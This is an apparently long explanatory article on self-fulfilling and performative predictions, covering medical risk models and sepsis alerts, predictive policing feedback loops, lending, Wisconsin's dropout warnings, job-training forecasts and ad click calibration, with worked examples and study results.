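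The general setting has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. The old policy treated everyone or no one. The new policy treats patients whose forecast is above a cutoff. The cutoff lies between the two groups' forecasts, so only one group is treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if either group's outcomes get worse under the new policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. This use of "self-fulfilling" is loose, since the forecast of 50% for fast-growing tumours did not come true.

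Only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. Either the group with the better outlook has improved or the group with the worse outlook has deteriorated. The old policy determines which group changed, so it also determines what a change in AUC means:

| Who gets treatment now | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
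| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row. A hospital that had admitted every pneumonia patient and then sent the low-risk ones home would be in the third row. If asthmatic and other patients were equal in number, the death rates above would mean that the AUC fell from 0.59 to 0.40, and this fall does indicate harm. The factory that began servicing its worn machines is in the last row, where a fall indicates benefit. A hospital that withdrew every model with a falling AUC would therefore withdraw some that were saving lives.

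None of this depends on the model's accuracy on old records. If a treatment helps both groups and goes to the patients with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall, whether the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor outlook. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients expected to do badly.

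The table is less useful for real hospitals, where models have many inputs and doctors rarely treated all patients or none before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm. Their definition of harm is also based only on the predicted outcome, so a policy that spared patients severe side effects but slightly reduced six-month survival would count as harmful, though some patients might prefer it.

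### Calibration before and after deployment

The radiotherapy model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. A reliability table would have shown this gap. For this simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records becomes miscalibrated after any change of treatment that alters a group's outcomes, assuming the mix of patients stays the same.

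For a group x, let μ₀(x) be the share of patients with the outcome under the old policy and μ_f(x) the share under the new one. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the chances of the outcome with and without treatment. Let π₀(x) be 1 if the old policy treats the group and 0 if it doesn't, and define π_f(x) the same way for the new policy.

1. The new policy treats only one of the two groups, so the model must give them different forecasts. All patients with the same forecast therefore belong to the same group.
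2. The model was calibrated on the old records, so its forecast for group x is μ₀(x).
3. If the model is also calibrated after deployment, the same forecast equals μ_f(x). Hence μ_f(x) = μ₀(x) for both groups.
4. A group's outcome rate is p₁(x) if the policy treats it and p₀(x) if not. The change in the rate is therefore μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (p₁(x) − p₀(x)).
5. By step 3 this product is zero, so one of its factors must be zero. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment has no effect on the group's outcome rate.

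The old policy treated both groups alike and the new one doesn't, so exactly one group's treatment changed. The model remains calibrated if and only if that change made no difference to the group's outcome rate.

The proof concerns averages, so a treatment could still help some members of a group and harm as many others. Step 1 can also fail when there is more than one feature. For example, a model might assign a 40% risk to two equally large groups of patients. If a new treatment lowers the risk to 30% in one group and raises it to 50% in the other, the forecast stays calibrated even though the treatment affected both.

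In the simple setting, the calibration error equals the new policy's effect on survival, so the 20-point gap for fast-growing tumours means the policy lowered those patients' survival by 20 points. A real hospital couldn't be sure of this from its records, because the gap might also reflect sicker patients or a change in other care. The hospital might conclude that the model is out of date and retrain it.

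### Retraining on treated patients

A retrained model learns from patients whose doctors had already seen the old model's scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. Suppose 30% of patients on the drug have an emergency admission within a year, compared with 10% of similar patients who don't take it. Doctors see the old model's high scores for patients on the drug and take nine in ten of them off it.

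The data for the next model still list all of these patients as taking the drug, because they were taking it when the hospital calculated their scores. But only 12% have an emergency admission, so the new model rates the drug as nearly harmless. If the new model replaces the old one, doctors have little reason to stop prescribing the drug, and the emergency admission rate can return to 30%.

Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to more treatment, and so to a lower risk. As the model is repeatedly retrained, its scores then alternate between too high and too low, and they settle only if their effect on risk is weak enough. Even then, they don't generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes for the money spent on treatment.

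A better method of fitting the model doesn't necessarily make it more accurate in use. Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which each new model would be more accurate than the last if nobody acted on the scores, but is less accurate when people do. A hospital that looked only at measured performance might reject a real improvement. Liley and colleagues consider ordinary retraining appropriate if doctors use a score only to tell patients their outlook, not to choose treatments.

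Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury during the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

| What the hospital does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a model of death risk and retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
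| Uses a kidney injury model, then builds a model of death risk | The model of death risk loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If a model had left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged, the largest loss in the table would reduce that to 49, and the model would wrongly flag the other 51. In the second scenario, the hospital has never retrained a model. Its new model does worse because doctors acting on a different model's predictions have changed which patients die.

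The researchers simulated the effects of using the models rather than observing how doctors responded to them. The wide ranges show how much damage is possible under the simulations' assumptions. A hospital whose doctors mostly ignore the scores should expect less damage.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctors

Doctors' actions can also affect a score through its inputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many American hospitals use software that warns of it. The software reads the patient's electronic record, which includes the tests and drugs that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. The software can therefore appear to predict sepsis when it is detecting the doctors' suspicion.

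Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of health records software. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. As signs that doctors had begun to act, they took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a blood test used when sepsis is suspected. The results depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

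| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance, since 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. The usual test, in the middle row, misses much of the problem because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had begun to act before the patient met the formal criteria. Some of the drop may instead occur because predictions made earlier in a stay are based on less information.

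*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in two county emergency departments. The median warning time before sepsis began was 0 minutes.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures were excluded. When the model flagged a patient correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order.

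However, doctors saw the alerts during this study, which counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could therefore have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same as before and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

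In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the second version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors the scores. For the same definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89. It didn't fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. The model could still give doctors some warning, though less than one would expect from an AUC of 0.89.

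Even this cutoff can be too late. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, points out that a doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering anything. The model would then receive data from the doctor's closer monitoring and extra notes before any sign of treatment.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether a model is evaluated per patient or per prediction. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but a nurse on the ward has to respond to one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The scores are also not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

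### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a conditional forecast, which medical statisticians call prediction under interventions. In the radiotherapy example, it would put the chance of survival at 70% with or without treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, and at 50% with treatment and 30% without it for patients with fast-growing tumours. The medical centre could then see which patients needed the treatment. The two numbers also help when a treatment works but isn't worthwhile, for instance because the risk is very low without it.

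Estimating these numbers from ordinary records requires data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked frail and nobody recorded frailty, the drug will look worse than it is. Van Geloven and colleagues also call for data on when patients started and stopped treatment. Randomised trials avoid the bias from unrecorded factors such as frailty, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients whom doctors later see. Predictions about long-term treatment are also harder to make when patients drop out or stop taking a drug.

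Another remedy is to record which patients received treatment because of a score. Vaid and colleagues recommend this because most proposed ways of correcting a retrained model need this information. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking these patients promptly. They are hard to identify because a doctor who orders antibiotics after seeing an alert may have been about to order them anyway. A log can record that the alert came first, but not what the doctor would have done without it.

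Liley and colleagues suggest holding the score back from a random group of patients. Doctors treat these patients without seeing the score, so their outcomes show the risks a new model should predict. Comparing them with everyone else also shows whether using the score helps. However, patients in the group miss any benefit from the score. If acting on a score prevents 20 emergency admissions per 1,000 patients, holding it back from 1,000 patients leads to about 20 extra admissions. A group of that size lets the hospital estimate an average risk near 10% to within about two percentage points. Halving that margin would require 4,000 patients and lead to about 80 extra admissions. Estimates for particular kinds of patients would require an even larger group.

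Hospitals could also keep the old score and use a new one alongside it. Doctors would act on the first score, then on a second that predicts the risk remaining after that treatment, so each score would still apply to the situation it was trained for. Liley and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, repeating this process can bring all patients towards the same level of risk. But the cost of the repeated treatment has no fixed limit, and in some of their examples the scores behaved chaotically.

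van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Some caregivers, chosen at random, see the score and others don't, and the researchers compare how their patients fare. This measures harm or benefit directly, whatever happens to the AUC or the calibration. It also avoids a weakness of comparing outcomes before and after deployment, since other changes in care affect both groups alike. Such trials take time and money, and a trial of one version doesn't establish that the next will be safe. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) looks for savings by reusing data, with sepsis prediction as one of its case studies.

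### Regulators and reporting standards

Regulators have focused on whether models stay accurate. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2025 review, the US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles call for monitoring after deployment, but this seems to mean mostly monitoring predictive performance. The principles also let developers describe certain updates in advance so that they don't need new approval for each one. The European Medicines Agency's paper on AI recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance only. For the radiotherapy model, such monitoring would have shown an improving AUC.

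Liley and colleagues had already warned that an earlier American proposal to allow updates was potentially seriously flawed, because updating can introduce bias. They contrasted it with European rules that treated each updated score as a new product and required a separate evaluation. That evaluation could catch the problem but would be expensive to repeat.

Researchers use TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, to report prediction models and PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool, to assess their quality and risk of bias. Van Geloven and colleagues propose that both should cover the treatment conditions under which a prediction holds. The pneumonia model's developers would then have had to state that its risks applied to patients who received the hospital's usual care, including intensive care for those with asthma.

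Such a statement would help doctors interpret a score, but would not show whether using the score helps patients. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI when they evaluated the model, but did not design their study to measure whether the alerts reduce deaths.

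## Police patrols and school dropout warnings

Police learn of many crimes, such as drug possession, only if an officer is there to see them. A forecast that sends officers to a district therefore increases the number of crimes recorded there, even if it doesn't change how many crimes people commit. Hospitals, by contrast, usually find out whether a patient developed sepsis even if no alert sounded.

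Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but a forecast places 80% of it in district A. If the police send 80% of their patrols there, about 80% of the crimes that officers discover will be in A. The forecast will then look accurate when checked against these records.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied what happens when the police keep updating such a forecast. Their simplest model has one officer, two districts, and an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B:

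1. Each morning, the police draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. The officer spends the day in the district of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is the forecast of district A's share of crime. Ideally, each district's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

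If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of the days spent in either district, the ideal split is even, but the urn doesn't tend towards it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on where the officer finds the first few crimes. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls from old records, A's long-run share averages 60% and has about a 95% chance of lying between 50% and 70%. New data don't correct the old imbalance, because each district gains balls in proportion to the patrols it already receives.

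Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 11% of days in B and 10% in A. B should get 52.4% of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that its share instead approaches 100%. When patrols are split evenly, B gains 11 balls for every 10 A gains, so B then gets more patrols, which widens the gap.

This can take a long time if the urn keeps every record. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, B would typically have only about 61% of patrols after 10,000 discovered crimes, and one officer would need more than 250 years to discover that many. The drift is faster if the police discard old records. If each forecast uses only the crimes discovered since the previous one, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by about a tenth with each update, and B has 90% of patrols after 23 updates.

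Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, and the forecast gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes. B's share of patrols then settles at 73%, which is much better than 100% but still above the correct 67%.

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding some of the discovered crimes. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and add a ball for the discovery only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If A gets 90% of patrols, this discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates of 10%, 1,000 days of patrols lead to about 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B, and the police keep about nine of each. The corrected urn settles at the true ratio of crime rates. Weighting each crime in inverse proportion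 to its district's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding anything, and survey statisticians have long used such weights.

The correction assumes that an officer is equally good at discovering crime in both districts. For reported crimes, it assumes that residents of both are equally likely to call the police. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call, the corrected forecast will still be too low there.

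### Oakland and Los Angeles

The urn is a simplified version of software that some police forces have used. PredPol, a large American supplier, published an algorithm adapted from models of earthquakes, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place. The predicted rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the place's background rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there, θ is the number of further crimes that each one is expected to set off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

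Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied this algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 to see which places it would have marked for extra patrols. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

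So far there is no feedback, since the algorithm only repeats a pattern in the old records. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. As these extra crimes entered the data, the gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted places and elsewhere grew.

Critics objected that the survey estimates place drug users at their homes, although people don't always use drugs there, and that PredPol works from crime reports and doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records included incidents that led to no arrest, and that the loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is correct, but the loop depends on the 20% figure, which the researchers chose for the simulation. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that the software never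 directed patrols in Oakland, where the police decided against using it.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. For the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, the survey estimates implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the first. An urn model that gradually dropped old records moved towards sending every patrol there within 1,000 simulated days. Forecasts from PredPol's algorithm, retrained daily on the latest 180 days, varied greatly between runs. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share.

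The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from an algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol.

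The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Relative to reported crimes, arrests were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on analyst days.

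This is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's did not change who was arrested that day, but weak evidence about feedback. The forecasts used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually make whether or not a patrol is nearby. The two kinds of days also alternated at random in the same neighbourhoods. If the records had become more lopsided over the months, the algorithm and the analysts would both have used them, so comparing the two would not have revealed the change. Brantingham and colleagues also point out that arrests could be biased under both maps, and that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that leave more to an officer's discretion.

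The Oakland simulations show what would happen if officers found more crime wherever they were sent, but they don't measure how much more officers actually find. The Los Angeles trial measured real patrols, but it used data for which the feedback loop should be weak. Testing the loop directly would require keeping whole districts on one system for years, with separate records.

Patrols can also prevent crime. At average patrol levels in Los Angeles, reported crime fell by 7.4% when police patrolled the algorithm's boxes and by 3.5% when they patrolled the analysts' boxes, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. A patrol that deters burglars makes a burglary forecast look too high, but the same patrol may find drugs and make a drug forecast look right.

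### Loans never granted

Discovered crimes are selective outcomes, like the repayments a bank sees only on loans it grants. An employer sees the work only of people it hires, and a parole board learns about reoffending only among prisoners it releases. A company that lets an AI system handle only some tasks alone likewise sees how well the system works alone only on those tasks.

A bank that uses default forecasts to decide who gets a loan can discover some forecast errors but not others. Suppose it refuses everyone with a forecast default risk above 15%. Two groups of applicants would each default 10% of the time if they got loans, but the model forecasts 5% for the first group and 20% for the second. The bank lends to the first group, sees that 10% default, and corrects the forecast. It never lends to the second group, so it has no repayment data with which to correct the 20% forecast.

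Missing data can be harder to notice in police records than in the bank's records. The bank knows it has no outcomes for refused applicants, but police records may show no discovered crimes in a district without patrols. If a model treats those records as complete, it will forecast little crime there.

The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves one in 20 and gives each of them 20 times the usual weight, they represent the whole group. But they don't provide much information at first. Among 1,000 such applicants, the bank would make 50 loans and see about five defaults if the true risk is 10%, or ten if it is 20%. Chance could easily change either number by two or three.

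### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools find out whether students graduate regardless of the forecast, so they don't have this problem. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave middle-school students a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores, family income and facts about the school. Staff could look up the scores on a website and give extra help to students at risk.

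Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students who received scores in eighth grade. The scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

The scores were much too low when read as probabilities of graduating. About 80% of white students with scores around 35 graduated, as did about 80% of non-white students with scores around 60. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

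To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below a cutoff. The state labelled students high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5. It recommended that schools attend to these students first. Students with totals of 78.4 and 78.6 are likely to be very similar, but only the first gets the label. If the first group graduates more often, the label probably made the difference. The effect to be estimated is

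τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5],

where u is the score plus the margin, and Y(high) is 1 if the student would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 if not. Y(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap where the lines met it. They used only students within one point of the cutoff, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

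| Change of label | Students | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

These results are compatible with no effect or a large one. A gain of five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. When the researchers included students within two points of the cutoff, the first estimate fell to 2.4, with an interval that again included zero. The comparison also covers only students near the cutoff, so it can't show how a warning affected a student with a score of 40, or what would have happened without any scores.

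Successful warnings can't plausibly explain most of the error. They would make the scores too low, since students whom schools helped would graduate more often than predicted. But the graduation rate for white students with scores of 35 was about 45 points higher than predicted, while the estimated effect of a high-risk label near the cutoff is about five points.

Liu and colleagues note that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, which may be one reason for a weak effect. They also note that the state did not systematically record what schools did in response. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, an early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year. According to Perdomo and colleagues, it had no effect on other outcomes such as suspensions and low grades, but *Unpacking the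 "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that it also reduced course failure. In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing its system while it explored other tools.

### Schools or individual students

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features, including data on individual students, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, funding and local incomes. They then compared the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model, about the share that the state labelled high-risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with individual data and 68% in the group chosen without it.

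They argue that this difference doesn't matter for choosing whom to help. In a year group of 65,000, each list has about 7,150 students. If tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, and neither list's graduation rate is already close to 100%, tutoring either list would add about 360 graduates.

This depends on tutoring having the same effect on both groups. Tutoring might instead enable one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. The individual list contains about 2,790 such students and the school-level list about 2,290, so tutoring would then add about 350 on-time graduates with the first and 290 with the second. The study doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. A school-level list also misses struggling students in successful schools.

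However, the school-level approach has a practical advantage because it points to help that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

Facts about schools and districts predict well partly because they change slowly. A poor district with a low graduation rate this year will probably have one next year too, unless someone intervenes. A score can therefore stay accurate because nobody acted on it, as the calibration theorem for treatment decisions implies for medical models. A forecast that correctly puts the graduation rate without extra help at 70% will look perfect if schools ignore it, but five points too low if their help raises the rate to 75%.

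Help prompted by the warnings may barely change the AUC. If the graduation rate of Wisconsin's high-risk students had been five points lower without the warnings, the three risk groups would still have been in the same order. The system's AUC of 0.80 therefore can't show whether the warnings worked.

### Testing whether a prediction changed the outcome

A cutoff like Wisconsin's allows a fair comparison if students on either side are otherwise alike and nobody can adjust scores to cross it. The Wisconsin researchers found no unusual cluster of students on one side, and students on both sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

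Without a cutoff, an analyst might try to fit a model that predicts the outcome from both a person's features and the prediction that person received. This usually fails because most models always give the same prediction for the same features, so the records don't show what a different prediction would have done (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*).

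For example, suppose a school's warning score is 2x, where x is the number of weeks a student has missed, and the records show a dropout risk of 6x percentage points. Each missed week may add 6 percentage points while the warnings have no effect, or each week may add 8 while each point of the warning score lowers the risk by 1 percentage point because the school offers help. Both explanations fit every record, since 8x − 2x = 6x. But if a new model gives a score of 4x, a student who missed five weeks has a 30% risk under the first explanation and a 20% risk under the second.

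Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that past data can separate the two effects under any of three conditions:

- **Random variation in the predictions.** If the school adds random noise to its scores, students with the same attendance get different warnings, and the difference in their outcomes shows what the warnings do. This works only for new models whose predictions lie within the range that the noise covered.
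- **A prediction formula more complex than the direct effect of the features.** If the score is 2x + x² and missed weeks have a straight-line effect on dropout, any curve in the outcomes must come from the warnings.
- **Predictions that fall into separate categories.** Risk labels change abruptly while the features change smoothly, so a jump in outcomes at the boundary reveals the effect of the label.

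The second condition depends on knowing the shape of the direct effect. If missing many weeks of school does disproportionate harm by itself, the method will wrongly attribute the extra harm to the warnings. The second and third conditions also require the effects of features and predictions to add up, so that a warning does as much for one student as for another. Randomisation needs neither assumption, but it means giving some people predictions that the institution knows to be slightly wrong. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates partly by chance.

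In simulations based on census data, a little noise was enough to recover the effect. When none of the conditions held, the fitted model was worse with the prediction as an input than without it.

All three methods require the institution to have stored its past predictions, which few public datasets include. They also assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That assumption could fail in a school where tutoring one student leaves less time to tutor another.

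Perdomo and colleagues tried this approach in Wisconsin as a second test. The state trained a new model every year, so students with the same features could receive slightly different scores in different years. The researchers treated these differences as if random. A model that included the old scores and labels predicted graduation with an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.862 for a model without them. This gives no sign that the scores influenced graduation, although the yearly models differed so little that the test could easily miss a modest effect.

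### Job training in Germany

An employment office might predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people job training. If it tries this in one region first, it will want to know whether a model built from that region's data will work for the whole country. But the job training changes who finds work in the region, and later in the country too.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than on the sample it learned from, when the sample, the population or both react to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample behave in ways that confirm the predictions, while the rest of the population does the opposite. The office would then see excellent results in the trial region and poor ones everywhere else.

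They illustrated this with German labour records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Treating these changes as reactions to predictions, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that a retrained model's logarithmic loss would be at most 0.3 higher in the population than in the sample. This limit is loose, since a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of only 0.69. Reactions account for 0.29 of the limit and the sample's limited size for only 0.01, so a larger sample would barely lower it unless a smaller share of people reacted.

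In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at the highest predicted risk. They assumed that everyone trained found a job. The more people the office trained, the weaker the guarantee became for the model it then used nationally. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. For the tightest guarantee, they recommend keeping the model that was fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later samples only to estimate how many people will react.

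The records did not include any predictions, so the exercise doesn't measure how German jobseekers respond to them. The trade-off also concerns what the office can guarantee when it knows how many people changed but not how they changed. If the office assigned some training places at random, it could compare people who received training with similar people who didn't, and learn from the changes it caused how well the training works.

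## Recommendations and advertising

Video sites, search engines and advertisers mostly forecast clicks. If a platform predicts a 3% click rate for an ad, it expects three clicks for every 100 times it shows the ad. The rate also depends on where the ad appears and who sees it.

A search result's position strongly affects how often people click on it. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) rearranged people's Google results in an experiment. The result that Google ranked first received 43% of clicks in its usual place, but only 24% when they moved it down one place. A forecast of 43% is therefore correct only if the result stays at the top. Clicks also depend on a person's tastes, which earlier recommendations may have helped form. Someone who now clicks on most chess videos might never have watched one if the site hadn't suggested it.

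Click forecasts can go wrong in three ways. First, a platform shows the items with the highest forecasts, and many of those forecasts are high because they are overestimates. This selection effect would occur even if recommendations influenced nobody. Second, the platform trains its next model on clicks that its own choices helped cause. Third, its recommendations may change what people like.

### Why the chosen ad is overestimated

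Suppose ten ads each have a true click rate of 2%, and a model estimates each rate. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The estimates are right on average over all ten ads, but the platform shows the ad with the highest estimate, and the largest of ten such errors averages about 0.77 points. The platform therefore expects a click rate of about 2.8% and gets 2%. If a click is worth $1, the platform would bid up to 2.8 cents for a display slot worth 2 cents.

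Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) call this maximisation bias in *Calibration Matters*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize. A platform that bids for display slots can suffer from maximisation bias when it picks an ad and from the winner's curse when its bid wins.

The ten estimates are unbiased for each ad, but they aren't calibrated, since any ad estimated at 2.8% has a true rate of 2%, whether or not the platform shows it. The remedy is to pull extreme estimates towards the average. Fan and colleagues replace each prediction with

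λ × prediction + (1 − λ) × average prediction,

where λ = 1 − (variance due to estimation error) / (variance of the predictions across ads).

They measure the estimation error by training the model a second time with a different random start and comparing the two sets of predictions. For click models, they apply the formula to the log-odds of a click. In the example, all the variation between predictions is error, so λ is 0 and every ad gets a forecast of 2%. If the true rates also varied between ads with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, λ would be ½, and a prediction of 3% would become 2.5%. The ads stay in the same order as long as λ is above zero.

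Fan and colleagues tested the correction on 15 million records from the advertising company Criteo, using a recommendation model that Meta had released publicly. Among the 2% of test cases with the highest predictions, the model predicted 3.2% too many clicks. With the correction, it predicted 0.4% too few. Four standard calibration methods still predicted between 1.6% and 2.3% too many, because they correct a model's errors over all cases without accounting for the later selection.

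The correction doubles the work of training but adds none when the platform serves an ad. The alternative of using one model to choose the ad and another to predict its click rate would double the work of serving every ad. Fan and colleagues assume that the chance of a click, given the recorded features, is the same in the old and new data, so their correction doesn't account for recommendations that change how people behave.

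### Training on clicks the system caused

Suppose two equally appealing articles would each get clicks from 10% of visitors at the top of a page and 6% further down. The site happens to put article A at the top and B below it, so its records show click rates of 10% for A and 6% for B. A model that ignores position rates A as more appealing and keeps it at the top. Its forecasts keep matching the click rates because the site never puts B first.

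Similarly, in the search experiment, whichever result the researchers put first got the most clicks on average. Each order was therefore close to performatively stable, since retraining the search engine on the resulting clicks would have changed it little. But Google's top result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there, so Google's own order wasn't arbitrary.

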